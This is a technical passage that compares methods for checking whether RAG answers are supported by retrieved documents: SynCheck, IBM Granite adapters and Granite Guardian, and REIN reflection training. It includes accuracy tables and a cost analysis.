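For Llama, the full method raised faithfulness by nine points and shortened the answers by about a third. Multiplying faithfulness by answer length for each task shows roughly how the average answer changed, from 5.9 supported and 3.9 unsupported propositions to 4.2 supported and 2.0 unsupported. So the method removed about half of the unsupported propositions, but also more than a quarter of the supported ones.

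Much of the gain comes from stopping early. For Mistral, stopping before the first weak sentence produced more faithful but much shorter answers than the full method. These answers may be more faithful because models tend to drift from the source as they go on, or because short answers contain the easy facts.

The thresholds guarantee a minimum SynCheck score, which Wu and colleagues present as a way to guarantee a minimum level of faithfulness. Although nearly every sentence in Llama's answers had passed SynCheck, about 30% of the propositions still failed the automatic check. The method is also slow, taking roughly 30 seconds per answer for a 7B model on two graphics processors.

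### Separate groundedness judges

A developer can also use an existing model trained to check answers against documents, instead of assembling a detector. Another Granite adapter does this by reading the conversation, the documents and the answer, and giving each sentence a faithfulness range between 0 and 1. Its output could directly replace a support token.

Danilevsky and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth's question-answering set and counted a response as unfaithful if any of its sentences scored below 0.1. The other figures come from the RAGTruth paper.

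| Detector | Alarms that were right | Unfaithful responses caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite adapter | 67.6% | 77.4% | 72.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 61.6% | 76.3% | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 33.2% | 90.6% | 45.6 |

The adapter had the best F1 without training on RAGTruth's own annotations, which is a good sign for use on new material. But about a third of the responses it flagged were faithful, and it missed nearly a quarter of the unfaithful ones. An NLI-based method produced the adapter's training labels, so the adapter has probably learned some of that method's mistakes. Those mistakes don't raise its score here, because humans labeled RAGTruth. These figures are for whole responses, so its accuracy on single sentences could be lower.

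IBM also offers a complete model, Granite Guardian, for checking whether a document supports an answer. In an example from IBM's documentation, the source document gives July 16, 1964 as the date Jonas Mekas first showed the Andy Warhol film *Eat*, and December 24, 1922 as Mekas's date of birth. The answer gives his birth date as the date of the first showing. The event and the date both appear in the document, so a judge that relied on shared words would accept the answer. Granite Guardian marked it as unsupported and identified the wrong date. One example chosen by the developer isn't evidence of accuracy, but an auditor could build a useful test set from swaps like this one.

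Ollama's page for version 4.1 of the model, with 8 billion parameters, reports an average balanced accuracy of 0.760 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, and 0.5 is chance. Having the model write out its reasoning before the verdict raised the figure only to 0.764. According to Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* documentation, this mode takes longer and produces more text, so on these numbers it is hard to justify for routine checks. It may be worthwhile when a person will read the explanation.

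Granite Guardian outputs "yes" when it detects a problem, so "yes" on groundedness means that the answer is not supported. A developer who reads it as approval will invert every label. IBM has trained and tested the model only on English.

The relevance token can also be replaced with an answerability adapter. Before the generator starts writing, the adapter takes the question and all the retrieved passages and classifies whether the passages contain enough to answer it. This is close to the strictest of the earlier definitions of relevance, applied to the whole set of passages.

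The adapter's accuracy depends heavily on the passages. On one test with MT-RAG, a benchmark of conversations, it recognised 89% of unanswerable questions. On a subset where each question came with five retrieved passages, it recognised only 37%, presumably because a retriever returns text that looks as if it should contain the answer. Plain Granite recognised only 8% of the unanswerable questions in that subset, but it accepted 97% of the answerable ones, compared with 88% for the adapter. IBM's *rag-intrinsics-lib* now includes an adapter for the newer Granite 4.0 family, so the published results for version 3.2 may not describe what a developer would install today.

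### Retraining the judgement itself

Self-RAG's generator learned its tokens by imitation, so its training never penalised it for endorsing a bad sentence it had written. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model with that penalty, but on a different kind of judgement.

A REIN model reasons to a draft answer, writes a short reflection that labels the draft correct, wrong or uncertain, and then gives a final answer or "I don't know". During training, software compares the draft with the known solution. The reflection receives +1 if its label matches and −1 if it doesn't, with "uncertain" counted as not endorsing the draft. Endorsing a wrong draft is therefore penalized as much as rejecting a correct one, and a model that doubts every draft is penalized whenever the draft is correct.

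A second reward deals with questions the model can't answer. The model attempts each question 16 times. "I don't know" earns a point if every attempt fails and loses a point otherwise.

Huang and colleagues measure false endorsement as the share of wrong drafts that are marked correct in the reflection. The precision of a support token has a different denominator, the number of segments given that token. In the invented audit, 30 of 42 unsupported segments had a favourable token, so the figure equivalent to false endorsement would be 71%. The table shows what each reward contributed for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

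| Training | Wrong drafts endorsed | Questions attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rewards only | 28% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| With the reflection reward | 19% | 100% | 85.2% |
| With the "I don't know" reward | 20% | 93.5% | 84.3% |
| With both | 11% | 93.8% | 85.0% |

The reflection reward cut false endorsements by about nine points in both comparisons without reducing accuracy. The reflection's verdict also ranked answers better than the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer, with an AUROC of 0.857 versus 0.779 on GSM8K and 0.786 versus 0.724 on harder mathematics problems. Three rounds of reflection reduced false endorsements to 6%, but the model became too cautious, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell to 77.9%.

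These results come from a recent preprint and deserve some caution. In one of its tables, all twelve baseline figures for a DeepSeek model are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B. This looks like a copying error, so the improvement reported for the DeepSeek model is unreliable. The Qwen results above don't depend on those figures.

A model can correctly decline to endorse its draft and still give a wrong final answer. Across four benchmarks, the Qwen model produced 747 wrong drafts. It corrected 82, replaced 210 with "I don't know" and gave a wrong final answer after the other 455. It had endorsed only about 84 of the 747 wrong drafts, so it gave at least 370 wrong final answers after declining to endorse the draft. Those reflections don't help a user who sees only the final answer.

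The larger obstacle to using REIN for RAG is that it checks whether a conclusion is correct, not whether a passage supports it. Huang and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems without retrieved passages. A version for support tokens would reward the generator when its token matches a strict entailment verdict on the sentence it just wrote. That would fix a weakness in Self-RAG's training, which used existing answers rather than the generator's own mistakes.

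But unlike mathematics problems, sentences about passages don't come with an answer key. Someone would have to label a very large number of generated sentences or use an entailment model to assign the reward. With an entailment model, the generator would also learn to reproduce that model's errors. Computing is a smaller obstacle, since Huang and colleagues needed only about 30 hours on two graphics processors for a full training run with its evaluation.

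### When the built-in token is enough

An outside judge costs money and makes mistakes of its own, which are the usual objections to using one. A support token adds one token to the generator's output, while Granite Guardian has more parameters than the 7B Self-RAG model and has to reread the passage for every check. Running it on all five candidates for each sentence could easily cost more than writing the answer.

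The mistakes matter most when the generator is already fairly good. For example, a judge that is right 76% of the time on both supported and unsupported sentences might check 1,000 sentences, of which 9.3% are unsupported, as in Llama's answers to web-search questions.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 71 | 22 | 93 |
| Supported | 218 | 689 | 907 |
| Total | 289 | 711 | 1,000 |

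Three out of four flags are false alarms. Software that deleted every flagged sentence would remove 218 good sentences along with 71 bad ones, which is rarely worthwhile. A person who reviewed the flags instead would read 289 sentences rather than 1,000 and could find about three quarters of the errors. The unsupported share falls from 9.3% to 3.1% among the sentences the judge accepts. The false alarms are therefore a strong reason not to delete sentences automatically, but only a weak reason not to use a judge to decide what people read.

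For ranking candidates, the built-in token is usually the sensible choice. The user doesn't have to believe the label, and the citation experiments on ASQA suggest that even a weak score can improve the choice. But ranking doesn't always help. When Wu and colleagues kept the best of six sampled answers according to SynCheck, a much better detector, faithfulness rose on the three RAGTruth tasks but fell on the biographies, probably because the sampled biographies were worse to begin with. Self-RAG has a more varied set of candidates to rank because they come from different passages.

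If readers will act on the label without opening the passage, the built-in token is not enough unless an audit on similar requests has shown that its positive labels are reliable. A reasonable arrangement is to use the token to choose among the five candidates and have an outside judge check only the winner, which adds one check per sentence instead of five. Because the judge plays no part in the selection, the winning sentence won't have been chosen for containing errors the judge misses.
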